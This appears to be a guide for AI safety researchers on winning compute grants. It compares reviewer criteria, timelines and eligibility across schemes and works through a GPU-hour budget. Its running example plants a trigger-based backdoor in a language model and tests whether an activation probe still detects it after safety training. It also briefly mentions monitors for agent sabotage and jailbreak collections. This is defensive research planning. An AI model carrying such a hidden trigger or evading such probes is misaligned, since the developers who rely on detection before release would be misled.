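Only the first criterion concerns the topic, and a proposal meets it by fitting NAIRR's list of topics, regardless of how serious the problem is. The NAIRR Pilot used almost the same six criteria in its first call in 2024. Safe and trustworthy AI was the main theme of that call, but five of the six criteria were still about whether the team could do the work and needed the machines. NSF's new operations centre may revise the criteria as it takes over from the pilot.

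Dahan and colleagues also list common mistakes. Some are about format, such as ignoring the required outline or putting references in the main document. More seriously, applicants fail to connect the amount they request to the experiments they describe ("show your math!") or give no evidence that they have worked at a similar scale. Some also write as if for a grant panel, which decides whether to back a line of research. Reviewers of a resource request decide whether particular jobs should run on particular machines, and they don't need a long list of the team's honours.

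But scientific merit still matters. The same list of mistakes includes failing to demonstrate it, and the suggested outline gives a little over a page to the scientific goal and about a page to the computing estimate. Applicants can support their case by citing earlier peer review or funding for the project.

Inadequate justification of the resources is the main reason for most reduced or denied allocations, according to ACCESS's *Prepare Requests*. ACCESS sees the decisions, so this is good evidence, though it gives no figures. The statement appears in its guidance for Maximize, the largest tier, where reviewers check that the applicant has calculated the totals correctly and explained the number of repeated runs. They can reject a request that lacks performance data for the code or doesn't describe the team's access to other computers.

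Smaller requests need less detail. Discover applicants describe their objectives and the kind of machine they need, and can ask ACCESS for advice on the rest. At the next tier, Accelerate, applicants must estimate the GPU-hours and break the estimate down by computation.

Canada's national competition, which is open to faculty at Canadian institutions, goes further than either American programme. In the round that closed in November 2025, reviewers judged feasibility on what a team would do and deliver, "and not on why it is important", according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC application guide*. Research methods, including the justification of the amount, made up 70% of the score, and the team's management and expertise the other 30%. A score of 2 or lower out of 5 meant no award. Reviewers also considered whether the project was likely to advance its field, so a trivial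 experiment would have lost marks even if the amount was calculated perfectly.

Some universities follow the same approach for their own machines. At NJIT, a public university in New Jersey, a committee judges large requests on their computational merit and justification, not on the general scientific merit of the research.

### How strong is the evidence?

None of these organisations appears to publish acceptance rates broken down by how applicants framed their projects. Even if one did, the comparison would be hard to interpret. Teams that have already run their code can write more concrete requests, so they might win more often because of their preparation rather than their wording. The claim that concrete requests do better therefore rests on official guidance and testimony.

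The people who run the reviews wrote the guidance, so it is reliable on what reviewers check. It supports the conclusion that leaving out the calculation hurts an application, but not the stronger claim that mentioning AI risk does. A sentence on the risk takes up little room, and a reviewer who doubts the risk can still approve a sound experiment.

The testimony from the Carnegie Mellon student behind Idle Words is weaker evidence. The student got 100,000 GPU-hours for two to three weeks of writing, which is an excellent result even if those hours would run an eight-GPU machine for 1.4 years, not 2.5. But the student mentions no rejections and doesn't compare different ways of making the case, so we can't tell which part of the group's approach worked.

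The student still gives sound practical advice, which is to choose a project and a team before writing and to look for a past proposal that the same scheme accepted. The student also recommends the Heilmeier Catechism, a set of questions for research proposals named after a former director of DARPA, the American defence research agency. One of the questions is "Who cares?", so even this advice allows for a brief explanation of why the work matters.

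BlueDot's criteria combine the two approaches. When BlueDot raised its ceiling to $10,000, it looked for concrete work in progress, a specific cost holding it back, and a reason to believe the work mattered for making AI go well. By late November 2026, it wanted a worthwhile direction, evidence that the applicant could make progress, and a clear role for the funding.

BlueDot has loosened its wording and now invites people to apply for time to explore something new. But a request for compute is still stronger if it is specific. An applicant who asks for "$900 to run our finished test on three more models", rather than "$900 for research", tells the grantmaker what the money will buy and that the test already exists.

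### Reviewers who ask why the work matters

Gateway, the British route for smaller projects, is the clearest exception to the pattern. UKRI scores applications on three questions:

- Does the project fit the programme and explain what is new about its use of AI?
- What will it produce, and how will that benefit the team and other researchers or innovators?
- How does it support the government's industrial strategy, missions or other policy priorities?

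Gateway assessors don't score the part of the form that contains the resource request. The team should still calculate the hours it needs, because it has only three months to use them.

A safety team could answer the third question by linking its work to digital technologies or defence, two of the eight sectors in the industrial strategy. It could also cite AI security as a policy priority, since the government funds an institute for it. The team could not answer any of the three questions with a general argument about human extinction.

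In the first-round application form for the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute suggested that applicants explain why their problem mattered and how it related to the fund's research priorities. Reviewers then considered whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, meaning that it would lead to tangible results other people could use. They also considered whether the team and its requested resources were likely to deliver. The budget had to be reasonable and essential to the project. Applicants therefore needed to explain well why their problem mattered, but most of the criteria were about the quality of the plan.

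Other safety funders take a similar view. The ARM Fund says in *Our grantmaking process* that it is most enthusiastic about applicants with a clear theory of change, meaning an account of how their work would reduce risk from AI. It also favours people with a record of valuable work, though it will consider those new to AI safety. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy referred applicants to a description of the threats their research might address.

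### What each reviewer needs to read

| Scheme | What reviewers judge | What to put first |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Fit, readiness, feasibility, need, experience, justified amount | The experiments, the calculation and evidence that the code runs |
| ACCESS, largest tier | Methods, research plan, efficient use of machines | The calculation and performance data |
| Canadian competition | Methods (70%), management and expertise (30%) | The methods and the reasons for the amount |
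| EuroHPC, AI for Science | Excellence, innovation and impact, quality of implementation | A clear scientific question and what the answer would add |
| Gateway | Novelty, outputs and benefits, government priorities | What is new and who will use the results |
| Alignment Project (closed) | Relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical results, team and resources | The alignment problem and how the project would help solve it |
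| BlueDot | Worthwhile direction, evidence of progress, clear role for funding | The next step and the cost that stands in its way |
| Foresight | Reduction of existential risk, concrete results within one to three years | How the result would reduce the risk |
| Anthropic and OpenAI credits | Fit with the company's research priorities | The topic, the models and the number of tokens |

Reviewers of supercomputer proposals may know little about AI safety. ACCESS tries to find experts in the applicant's field but warns that they may not know the exact subject, and says an outsider should be able to understand the proposal's goals and choice of method. An applicant should explain a term such as "backdoor" in a few words and say why a simpler experiment wouldn't do.

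Reviewers at a safety funder already accept that AI could be dangerous, so they learn nothing new from two paragraphs on the general risk. They need to know why this experiment matters, for example who would act differently if the detection method failed. A good answer might be that developers would stop relying on the method when deciding whether to release a model.

### A worked example: 1,500 GPU-hours

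Suppose a university team wants to know whether it can detect a hidden behaviour in a language model, and whether the detection method still works after safety training. The team trains an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters to give wrong answers to arithmetic problems whenever a trigger appears. It then tries to detect this behaviour with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations.

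The experiment has five conditions. One model is clean, three have different kinds of trigger, and one has a trigger followed by safety training. All five train on the same number of tokens, so differences between them won't be due to extra training. The team runs each condition with four random seeds, which set the random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. Without these repeats, the team couldn't tell a real effect from luck.

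| Item | Calculation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5 conditions × 4 seeds × 48 GPU-hours | 960 |
| Evaluation | 20 models × 12 GPU-hours | 240 |
| Failed runs | 25% of 1,200 | 300 |
| **Total** | | **1,500** |

A reviewer's obvious question is where the 48 hours come from. A standard rule of thumb gives the answer:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The team plans to train on 700,000 documents of 2,000 tokens each, or 1.4 billion tokens. One run needs 6 operations × 8 billion parameters × 1.4 billion tokens, or about 6.7 × 10¹⁹ operations.

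If each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes 168,000 seconds of GPU time, or 46.7 hours. Rounding up to 48 leaves a little time for loading data and saving the model. The evaluation figure needs a similar explanation. At one prompt a second, a test of 40,000 prompts takes just over 11 hours on one GPU, so 12 hours is reasonable.

The request needs to name the chip, because the number of GPU-hours depends on it. The assumed speed is about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum, which is realistic for well-written code but exceeds an A100's maximum. At 40% of an A100's maximum, each run would take about 150 hours, and the training alone would need about 3,000 GPU-hours.

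The team should also measure its code's speed instead of assuming it. If the code ran at only 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on an H100, each run would take 62 hours and the total would rise to about 1,860 hours. Applicants most often have to revise because their estimates include no measured speed, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Generalized Resource Estimation*, a guide for new users. Even a ten-minute test makes an estimate more credible.

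The team should run the test on the same number of GPUs as the real experiment, because GPUs lose time exchanging data. In the guide's example, two GPUs do about 1.76 times the work of one, an efficiency of 88%.

The NAIRR Pilot suggests allowing 18 to 20 bytes of memory per parameter, slightly more than the 16 used earlier. This model would need 144 to 160 gigabytes, plus memory for activations. Two H100s have 160 gigabytes in total, which leaves little or no room for the activations, so the team should plan on four. Each training run would then take 12 hours. Using four GPUs throughout, the full 1,500 GPU-hours would take just under 16 days, plus any time in the queue.

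The 25% allowance for failed runs is within the 20 to 30% that the NAIRR Pilot recommends for an early-stage project. A team with earlier experience can use its own record. If a previous project should have taken 1,000 GPU-hours but took 1,300, an allowance of 30% is easy to defend. The request should list a search for the best training settings on a separate line, since a reviewer can't tell whether a vague allowance covers it.

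Storage is easy to forget. At two bytes per parameter, the 20 finished models take up 320 gigabytes. The team also needs temporary space for checkpoints, the saved copies that let a run resume after a crash. By the guide's rules, a full checkpoint of this model could take up to 160 gigabytes, so keeping two for each of four simultaneous runs would take about 1.3 terabytes.

Applicants should use the method in the NAIRR Pilot's guide but not its numbers. In the guide's example, fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters takes only 38 gigabytes of memory, but the guide's rule gives about 140. The example may assume a method that trains only a small set of added weights, but the NAIRR Pilot doesn't specify one. An applicant who used the 38-gigabyte figure for full fine-tuning would probably request too few GPUs.

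### From a vague request to a specific one

Here is an invented example of how not to ask for the compute:

> Advanced AI systems may learn to deceive their developers, which could be catastrophic for humanity. We urgently need better detection methods. We request 5,000 GPU-hours to study hidden behaviours in large language models. Our results will help make AI safe.

A reviewer might agree with every word and still be unable to tell whether the team needs 500 GPU-hours or 50,000. The request doesn't identify the model, the experiment or the type of GPU, and it gives no sign that the team has ever trained a model. The rewritten version describes the experiment above:

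> We will test whether a probe on a language model's activations can detect a planted backdoor, and whether the probe still works after safety training. We will fine-tune an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters in five conditions, using four random seeds for each. Each run processes 1.4 billion tokens. In a test on four H100s, our code performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per GPU, so one run takes about 47 GPU-hours, which we round up to 48. Training takes 5 × 4 × 48 = 960 GPU-hours, and evaluating the 20 models at 12 GPU-hours each takes another 240. Adding 25% for failed runs brings our request to 1,500 H100-hours. We also request 320 GB of project storage and 1.3 TB of temporary space. Our department's machine has four GPUs with 24 GB each, which is too little memory for this training. Our code and data are ready, and we will publish both with the results.

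This version uses the word "safety" only for a type of training, but any safety researcher would recognize its purpose. It covers most of what NAIRR's reviewers look for, including the need for a larger machine. A full proposal would also explain how the project fits a focus area, give a timetable and describe the team's experience. The performance claim has to be true, so a team that hasn't tested its code should first get a small award or borrow a GPU to do so.

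The calculation also helps if a scheme offers less than the team requested. Each seed requires 375 GPU-hours across the five conditions, including evaluation and the allowance for failures. If the team receives only 1,125 GPU-hours, it can drop one seed and keep all five conditions. The applicant who made the vague request would have no obvious way to decide what to cut.

The same team could adapt the request for other reviewers by adding a few sentences, without changing the experiment or the amount. For a safety funder, it might write: "Developers may want to use probes to check models before release. If safety training hides a backdoor from the probe without removing it, a clean result would give them false confidence." For Gateway, it should explain what is new about the experiment and how British companies could use the published test to check open-weight models before building products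 on them.

A funder that gives cash also needs a price. 1,500 GPU-hours cost $4,110 at $2.74 per hour, but about $16,500 at Google Cloud's on-demand rate of $10.98. The applicant should name the provider and give the date of the quote.

### Describing safety work in a funder's terms

Many schemes have no category for AI safety, so researchers often have to describe their work as robustness, interpretability or security. This is honest when the term matches what the team will measure. The NAIRR Pilot's first call treated interpretability and robustness as safety aims.

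| Project | Accurate description | Misleading description |
|---|---|---|
| Search for prompts that defeat a model's refusals | Adversarial robustness or security | Improving chatbot reliability, if this hides the fact that the team will produce working attacks |
| Detect a planted backdoor from a model's activations | Interpretability and security | Making models more robust, because the project only tests detection |
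| Detect lies using only a model's answers | Evaluation of trustworthiness | Interpretability, because the team never looks inside the model |
| Test whether a monitor can catch sabotage by an AI agent | Security and oversight of AI agents | Robustness to outside attacks, because the agent itself is the suspected attacker |

The mistakes in the last column could lead a scheme to send the proposal to an expert on the wrong subject, or a reviewer to approve it in the hope of a result that the team never intended to produce. In the backdoor example, a reviewer who expected a more robust model would get a measurement of how well a probe works. Applicants can check a draft by asking whether its reviewer would recognise the project in the resulting paper.

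A description can also mislead by leaving something out. "Studying model reliability" may be a literally true description of a project that trains a model to deceive its users, but the reviewer would want to know about the deception, and the people who run the machine may need to know too. Dahan and colleagues tell applicants to declare restrictions on their code, data or outputs. A collection of working jailbreaks that the team plans to keep private may well qualify.

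Some projects can't be described accurately in a funder's terms. Work on model welfare isn't robustness or security, and a reviewer would learn almost nothing from seeing it called "trust". The researcher could apply to ACCESS, which has no list of preferred topics, or to a funder interested in model welfare.

Researchers with several projects can apply with one that fits the programme rather than relabelling another. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC) suggests that existing ACCESS users pick a part of their research that suits NAIRR's focus areas and is likely to succeed within 12 months. For example, a group that studies AI control could ask NAIRR for the GPU-hours to train and inspect a monitor, since that work fits interpretability and security. The group could then ask a safety funder to support its work on how developers should use the monitor.

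There is also a case for using the term "AI safety" in the proposal, even when another term would do, because reviewers who never see the field named have little chance to learn what good work in it looks like. One clause is enough, such as "this is a standard problem in AI safety research".

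## Speed, size and eligibility compared

The table below lists schemes that still had published application instructions in late 2026, ordered roughly from fastest to slowest. OpenAI's programme may have closed, so applicants should check that it is still open before applying.

| Scheme | Who may apply | Largest award | Stated time to access | Time to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Discover | Researchers at US institutions, including graduate students | 1.5 million credits, about 23,400 A100-hours | 1 to 2 business days for approval | 12 months, or the length of a supporting grant |
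| EuroHPC JU Playground | Small companies and start-ups | Small | 2 working days | 1 to 3 months |
| EuroHPC JU Fast Lane | Small companies and start-ups | 50,000 GPU-hours | 4 working days | 1 to 3 months |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Individuals and groups, with some countries excluded | $20,000 | About 5 days for a decision | Agreed for each grant |
| UKRI Rapid Access | Small and medium UK businesses | 20,000 GPU-hours | 2 weeks | 3 months |
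| NAIRR Start-Up | Staff and students of US organisations | Capped, amount not stated | 2 weeks for review | Up to 3 months |
| UKRI Gateway | Staff of UK organisations | 10,000 GPU-hours | About 1 month | 3 months |
| Anthropic credits | Safety researchers in supported countries | Usually $1,000 | Monthly review | Not stated |
| EuroHPC Development | Academia, industry, public bodies | Fixed, for writing and improving code | 2 weeks after a monthly cut-off | 6 or 12 months |
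| EuroHPC AI for Science | Scientists, public bodies, companies in EU-funded projects | Varies by machine | 1 month after a cut-off | 6 months |
| Google Cloud credits | Faculty, postdocs, PhD students | $5,000 | 6 to 8 weeks | 1 year |
| NAIRR research award | Staff and students of US organisations | No maximum stated | Up to 3 months, then 1 to 3 weeks for set-up | 12 months |
| ACCESS Maximize | Postdocs and above at US institutions | No fixed limit | 2 months after a closing date, twice a year | 12 months |
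| AWS credits | Faculty, research staff, graduate students | No cap for staff, $5,000 for students | 90 to 120 days | 1 year |
| OpenAI credits | Researchers with an affiliation | $1,000 | Quarterly review, then up to 4 weeks | 12 months |
| EuroHPC Regular | Academia, industry, public bodies | Large | 4 months after a cut-off, twice a year | 12 months |

The stated times cover different periods. Some start at submission and others at a cut-off that may be months away, and several end with a decision, not a working account. The ACCESS figure comes from Jetstream2, where an account can take up to four more hours to start working after the approval email, according to its user guide. A researcher who wants time on a different machine must also wait for its operator to approve the exchange of credits.

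### Why some large awards arrive first

Within a single provider, a larger award usually takes longer. EuroHPC approves a Playground request in two working days and a Fast Lane request in four. Its modes for academics take from two weeks to six months after the cut-off. NAIRR reviews Start-Up requests in two weeks but may take three months to review a full proposal. The extra time is mostly spent on review, because staff can check a small request themselves but send a large one to outside experts.

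Anthropic is an exception to the trade-off between speed and size. It reviews applications to its AI for Science programme on the same monthly schedule as applications from safety researchers, although it gives the scientists up to $20,000 over six months.

Across providers, the size of a grant doesn't reliably predict how quickly it comes. OpenAI's $1,000 grant can take about four months to arrive if the researcher has just missed a review. A European start-up can get approval for 50,000 GPU-hours, worth about $137,000 at the market rate, in four working days.

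Eligibility explains much of the difference. EuroHPC opens Fast Lane only to companies and doesn't rank their requests. OpenAI accepts applications from academics in every country its API supports and has to choose between them. Britain also gives small businesses a faster route than other applicants.

Spare capacity probably helps too, because a provider that has it has little reason to make small applicants compete. In January 2025, ACCESS reported that 90 Maximize projects had received an average of 90% of what they requested, and that its machines had room for more. These figures cover only one round, though, and demand for GPUs may have grown since.

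A researcher's employer can therefore affect the wait more than the proposal's quality does. Someone at a safety start-up in Berlin could be running jobs within a week, while a doctoral student at a university there has to wait for a cut-off date. An independent researcher in Berlin can use neither route and would do best to start with BlueDot or Anthropic. American rules depend less on the employer. Doctoral students can lead a Discover project, and ACCESS also accepts researchers at commercial companies if they agree to publish their work openly.

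### When waiting for more GPUs pays

A team that can start now on a few GPUs may wonder whether to wait for a bigger award. Suppose the project needs W GPU-hours. The team can use s GPUs immediately, or L GPUs after a delay of D hours. Starting now takes W/s hours, and waiting takes D + W/L hours. Waiting therefore finishes sooner only if:

W > D / (1/s − 1/L)

Eight GPUs available now will finish a project sooner than 64 GPUs available in twelve weeks if the project needs less than 18,432 GPU-hours. That break-even point is the twelve-week wait, 2,016 hours, divided by (1/8 − 1/64). At that size, both options take 96 days, including the wait. The upper estimate given earlier for a typical published project was lower, at about 11,800 GPU-hours.

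The next table gives the break-even point for other cases, assuming that the later award always provides 64 GPUs.

| GPUs available now | 2-week wait | 4-week wait | 12-week wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 341 GPU-hours | 683 GPU-hours | 2,048 GPU-hours |
| 4 | 1,434 GPU-hours | 2,867 GPU-hours | 8,602 GPU-hours |
| 8 | 3,072 GPU-hours | 6,144 GPU-hours | 18,432 GPU-hours |

A much bigger award lowers the break-even point only slightly. The break-even point can never fall below s × D, the work the small machine could do during the wait. With eight GPUs and a twelve-week delay, that minimum is 16,128 GPU-hours. Getting 1,000 GPUs instead of 64 would lower the break-even point by about 12%.

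The team can often start the project on eight GPUs and move to the 64 when they arrive. By then, 2,304 of the project's 18,432 GPU-hours will remain, which take a day and a half on 64 GPUs. The project then finishes after 85.5 days instead of 96. This works when the project consists of many separate runs, but a single long run may be hard to move between machines.

The formula leaves out several things that could change the decision:

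- **Money.** Running eight GPUs for 96 days costs about $50,500 at $2.74 an hour, far more than BlueDot's maximum. A Gateway award would also run out before the project finished. A small award that can't pay for the whole project isn't a real alternative to a large one.
- **Rejection.** If each application has a 50% chance and the team reapplies after every failure, the average wait doubles. In the main example, the break-even point also doubles, to 36,864 GPU-hours.
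- **Learning.** A team with eight GPUs completes its first 1,000 GPU-hours in just over five days. If those runs reveal a mistake in the design, it can fix the mistake long before the larger award would have arrived.
- **Queues.** A supercomputer may have thousands of GPUs, but L should be the number that the team can actually keep running.

### Queues on shared machines

On a shared supercomputer, a user submits a job and states how many GPUs it needs and for how long. A program called a scheduler starts the job when enough GPUs are free, usually giving some weight to how long the job has waited and how much GPU time its owner has used recently. If queues limited the team in the example to an average of 32 busy GPUs instead of 64, the break-even point would rise from 18,432 to 21,504 GPU-hours.

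Queues delay a project most when each run depends on the result of the last. The backdoor experiment described earlier has 20 training runs, each taking 12 hours on four GPUs, so running them one after another takes ten days. If the team submits each run only after the previous one finishes, and each waits 12 hours in the queue, the experiment takes 20 days. If the runs don't depend on each other, the team can avoid most of this delay by submitting all 20 at once, because they wait together and some may run at the same time.

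Many schedulers fit short jobs into gaps while they gather GPUs for a bigger one, so splitting a long run into shorter pieces, with a checkpoint at the end of each, can get it started sooner. An accurate time limit also helps, since a job with a 48-hour limit won't fit into a 14-hour gap even if it needs only 12 hours.

ACCESS advises researchers to request a less busy machine instead of just mentioning that they could use one. Applicants for an Accelerate award can state any deadlines they have, but this doesn't guarantee them priority.

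Queues are also why Idle Words recommends keeping some cloud credits for deadlines. A few hundred dollars is enough to repeat one run that a reviewer has questioned, but not to replace a full allocation if the queue stops moving a week before the deadline.

### A 1,500 GPU-hour project with ten weeks left

Suppose the team planning the backdoor experiment has ten weeks until a conference deadline. The full 1,500 H100-hours take 16 days on four GPUs. If the team also sets aside two weeks for analysis and writing, it needs access by day 40.

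| Route | Likely access | Enough compute? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Discover | Within about a week, if the machine's operator agrees | Yes | Best choice for an American university |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | Within about a week | Yes | Best choice for a European start-up |
| BlueDot | Decision around day 5, payment later | Yes | Best choice for an independent researcher |
| UKRI Rapid Access | About day 14 | Yes | Best choice for a small British business |
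| NAIRR Start-Up | Day 21 to 35, if set-up takes 1 to 3 weeks | Unclear | Good for a pilot |
| UKRI Gateway | About day 30 | Yes | In time, but with no second chance |
| EuroHPC Development | Day 14 to 45 | Depends on the machine | In time only if the cut-off is within 26 days |
| NAIRR research award | Possibly after day 50 | Yes | Too risky |
| Google Cloud credits | Day 42 to 56 | No | Too late and too small |
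| AWS credits | Day 90 to 120 | Possibly | Too late |

An American team should ask for a Discover award instead of the smaller Explore award, in case it can't get H100s. On the slower A100s, the experiment would need about 4,800 hours. The first half of an Explore award covers only about 3,100 A100-hours on Jetstream2, so the team would have to stop before finishing and write a progress report. The first half of a Discover award covers 11,700. The experiment would take 25 days on eight A100s, so the team would need access by day 31.

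A full NAIRR proposal is harder to time because accounts of the process differ. According to Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, requests received by the 15th get a decision by the end of the following month. That could take more than six weeks, and account set-up adds at least another week. Under the 2024 timetable, the decision would come by the end of the same month, which would be fast enough, but the team shouldn't count on that.

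A European university has the most trouble finding a suitable grant. The obvious route, AI for Science, may be far too big for this experiment. IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation from the Czech supercomputing centre, lists awards of 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours. With four GPUs per node, the smallest award would be 80,000 GPU-hours, or 53 times what the team needs. The presentation's figures for Fast Lane conflict with EuroHPC's own, so the team should check the current minimum. Development is the right size but is mainly for preparing code, so a cash grant may be simplest.

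At the median advertised price of $3.39 an hour, the experiment would cost about $5,100. BlueDot could cover that, and even a three-week delay in payment would leave enough time. A British university team could apply to both Gateway and BlueDot on the first day, telling each about the other application. If the team loses Gateway's draw, it may still have BlueDot's money.

The team also needs a smaller plan in case everything takes longer than expected. Using two random seeds instead of four would weaken the results, but the experiment would need only 750 GPU-hours, or eight days on four H100s. Access could then come as late as day 48.

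API credits don't help with this project because it needs the model's activations. For a black-box study, buying credits is the quickest option. Anthropic gives researchers an email address for urgent problems, such as running out of credits just before a major conference, but doesn't promise to provide more credits.

### Using a small award to get a large one

A small, fast award can pay for the pilot that justifies a larger request. The pilot shows how many GPU-hours each run takes and how often runs fail. It may also show that the main experiment isn't worth doing.

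Dahan and colleagues recommend that NAIRR applicants test each method and phase of the project separately, using subsets of different sizes. The backdoor team could train on 5%, 10% and 20% of its documents and record the time for each. If the time doubles whenever the data doubles, the team can estimate the full run with some confidence. If the time grows faster than that, the team has found a problem while it's still easy to fix.

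The pilot should run on the machine the team hopes to use later. For its busiest machines, ACCESS expects a Maximize proposal to include performance data from the requested machine, with the model set up as in the main experiment. For smaller requests, it may accept results from equivalent hardware, so a test on rented H100s is still useful.

The next window for Maximize proposals runs from 15 December 2026 to 31 January 2027, and awards start on 1 April. A team that gets an Explore award in early December has about eight weeks to collect its performance data, and can keep using that award until April. If it misses the January deadline and ACCESS repeats its 2026 dates, it will have to wait until October for a Maximize award.

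Staging is less reliable in Britain because no larger call has a date yet. A Gateway project is good preparation for one, but a team could finish its pilot with an excellent case for 100,000 GPU-hours and have no open call to submit it to.

The main drawback of staging is the gap between the two awards. If a team runs a three-month pilot and then waits four months for NAIRR, its main experiment can't start for seven months. The team can shorten this by sending the larger request as soon as it has measured how fast its code runs, before the pilot ends. It should also avoid asking for far more than the pilot needs, because ACCESS asks teams renewing a Maximize award to explain any large amount of unused time.

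A pilot can also mislead. One seed of the backdoor experiment uses 375 GPU-hours, which cost about $1,030 at $2.74 each. If the probe fails on every type of trigger, the team has a good reason to stop and save the other 1,125 GPU-hours. If it fails on only one type, that could just be bad luck with the seed.

### Research that goes stale while it waits

A long wait can also leave the model in the proposal out of date by the time the compute arrives. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch's finding that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and that the median stay at the top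 was about seven weeks. The data run to June 2026.

The wait for OpenAI's credits is four months, more than twice that long. A researcher who proposed to test the best available model would probably find that a newer one had overtaken it by the time the credits arrived.

A model can still be relevant after it loses first place, however, because people continue to use it and the new leader may be only slightly better. Epoch scores GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost completely. The top position changes about every seven weeks, but research goes out of date more slowly than that.

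Research is most at risk from a slow grant when its main result is a fact about one current model, such as how often it refuses harmful requests or which jailbreaks defeat it. The developer may fix the weakness or replace the model before the paper appears. Comparisons of the leading models go out of date just as quickly. These studies suit fast API credits or cash, and most are cheap enough for a small award.

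Research on methods stays useful longer. The backdoor experiment tests whether a probe can find a fault that the researchers planted, and a new commercial model doesn't change the result for the model they tested. A follow-up study would still have to check whether the method works on newer models. Work on why models learn in a particular way can also stay useful for years if developers keep training models in a similar way.

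Benchmarks are somewhere in between. The scores go out of date, but other people can run the same test on the next model. An applicant who expects a long wait can request credits for "the leading models at the time of the experiment" instead of naming one, and save some of the budget for a final run. The 2,000-prompt test described earlier costs $56 on Claude Opus 5.5, so adding a new model just before submission is affordable.

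### Do short timelines favour small, fast grants?

Some people expect AI systems to match humans at most kinds of work within a few years. If they are right, safety research has to produce results before then to be of much use, and waiting for a grant takes up a larger share of the time left. A three-month wait is 12.5% of a two-year period, compared with 2.5% of a ten-year period.

Slow decisions also delay a project at every funding stage. Lightspeed Grants, a fund that supported work on existential risk, argued that they make small experiments much slower, because researchers may wait months to try an idea and then months more to build on a good result. Three funding decisions take six months in total if each takes two months, but six weeks if each takes two weeks. Small grants are easier to decide quickly because a funder loses little when one fails.

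One reply is that careful review picks better projects. Suppose a funder can support ten projects, and five turn out to be useful after a quick review. A careful review takes three months longer and raises that to six. Suppose also that a useful result's value is proportional to the time developers have to apply it. With T months left, the quick review is worth 5T and the careful one 6(T − 3), so the careful review is better if more than 18 months remain. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that even someone with fairly short timelines could prefer the slower review.

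Careful review also matters more for some projects than others. Wasting $3,000 on a weak interpretability study does little harm. A project that produces working attacks or studies dangerous capabilities could do real damage, and a reviewer with five days may not notice the risk.

Funders can make some of these checks after the award instead of before. Lightspeed let applicants opt into a response within 14 days, compared with 30 to 60 days for everyone else. Evaluators with their own budgets could fund these urgent requests immediately, and Lightspeed planned to raise or lower each budget later based on how valuable their grants had been. This gives evaluators a reason to choose well without making applicants wait. But it works only if someone can judge the results fairly soon, which is difficult for research.

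Fairness is a more serious problem for fast grants, which tend to favour people close to the funder. BlueDot, for example, gives preference to its own community. But slow grants favour people who have a salary while they wait. An independent researcher with two months of savings can't use an award that takes four months, however fair the review is. Gateway combines a light review with a draw, which is a reasonable compromise because it takes about a month and depends less on personal connections.

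The argument from urgency is weakest for experiments that are useless below a certain size. Full fine-tuning of a model with 70 billion weights needs fourteen H100s at once, so a grant that pays for only eight isn't enough to run it. A study that needs dozens of models with planted flaws also has a minimum size. Ten researchers with $3,200 each can run ten pilots, but none of them can run a $32,000 experiment unless they pool their money.

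When time is short, a team with a big project may still do better to wait for a larger grant. If its project needs more than 18,432 GPU-hours, the team in the earlier example finishes sooner by waiting twelve weeks for 64 GPUs than by starting today with eight. Short timelines are therefore a good reason for funders to decide faster on grants of every size, as EuroHPC already does for start-ups, but not to make all their grants small.
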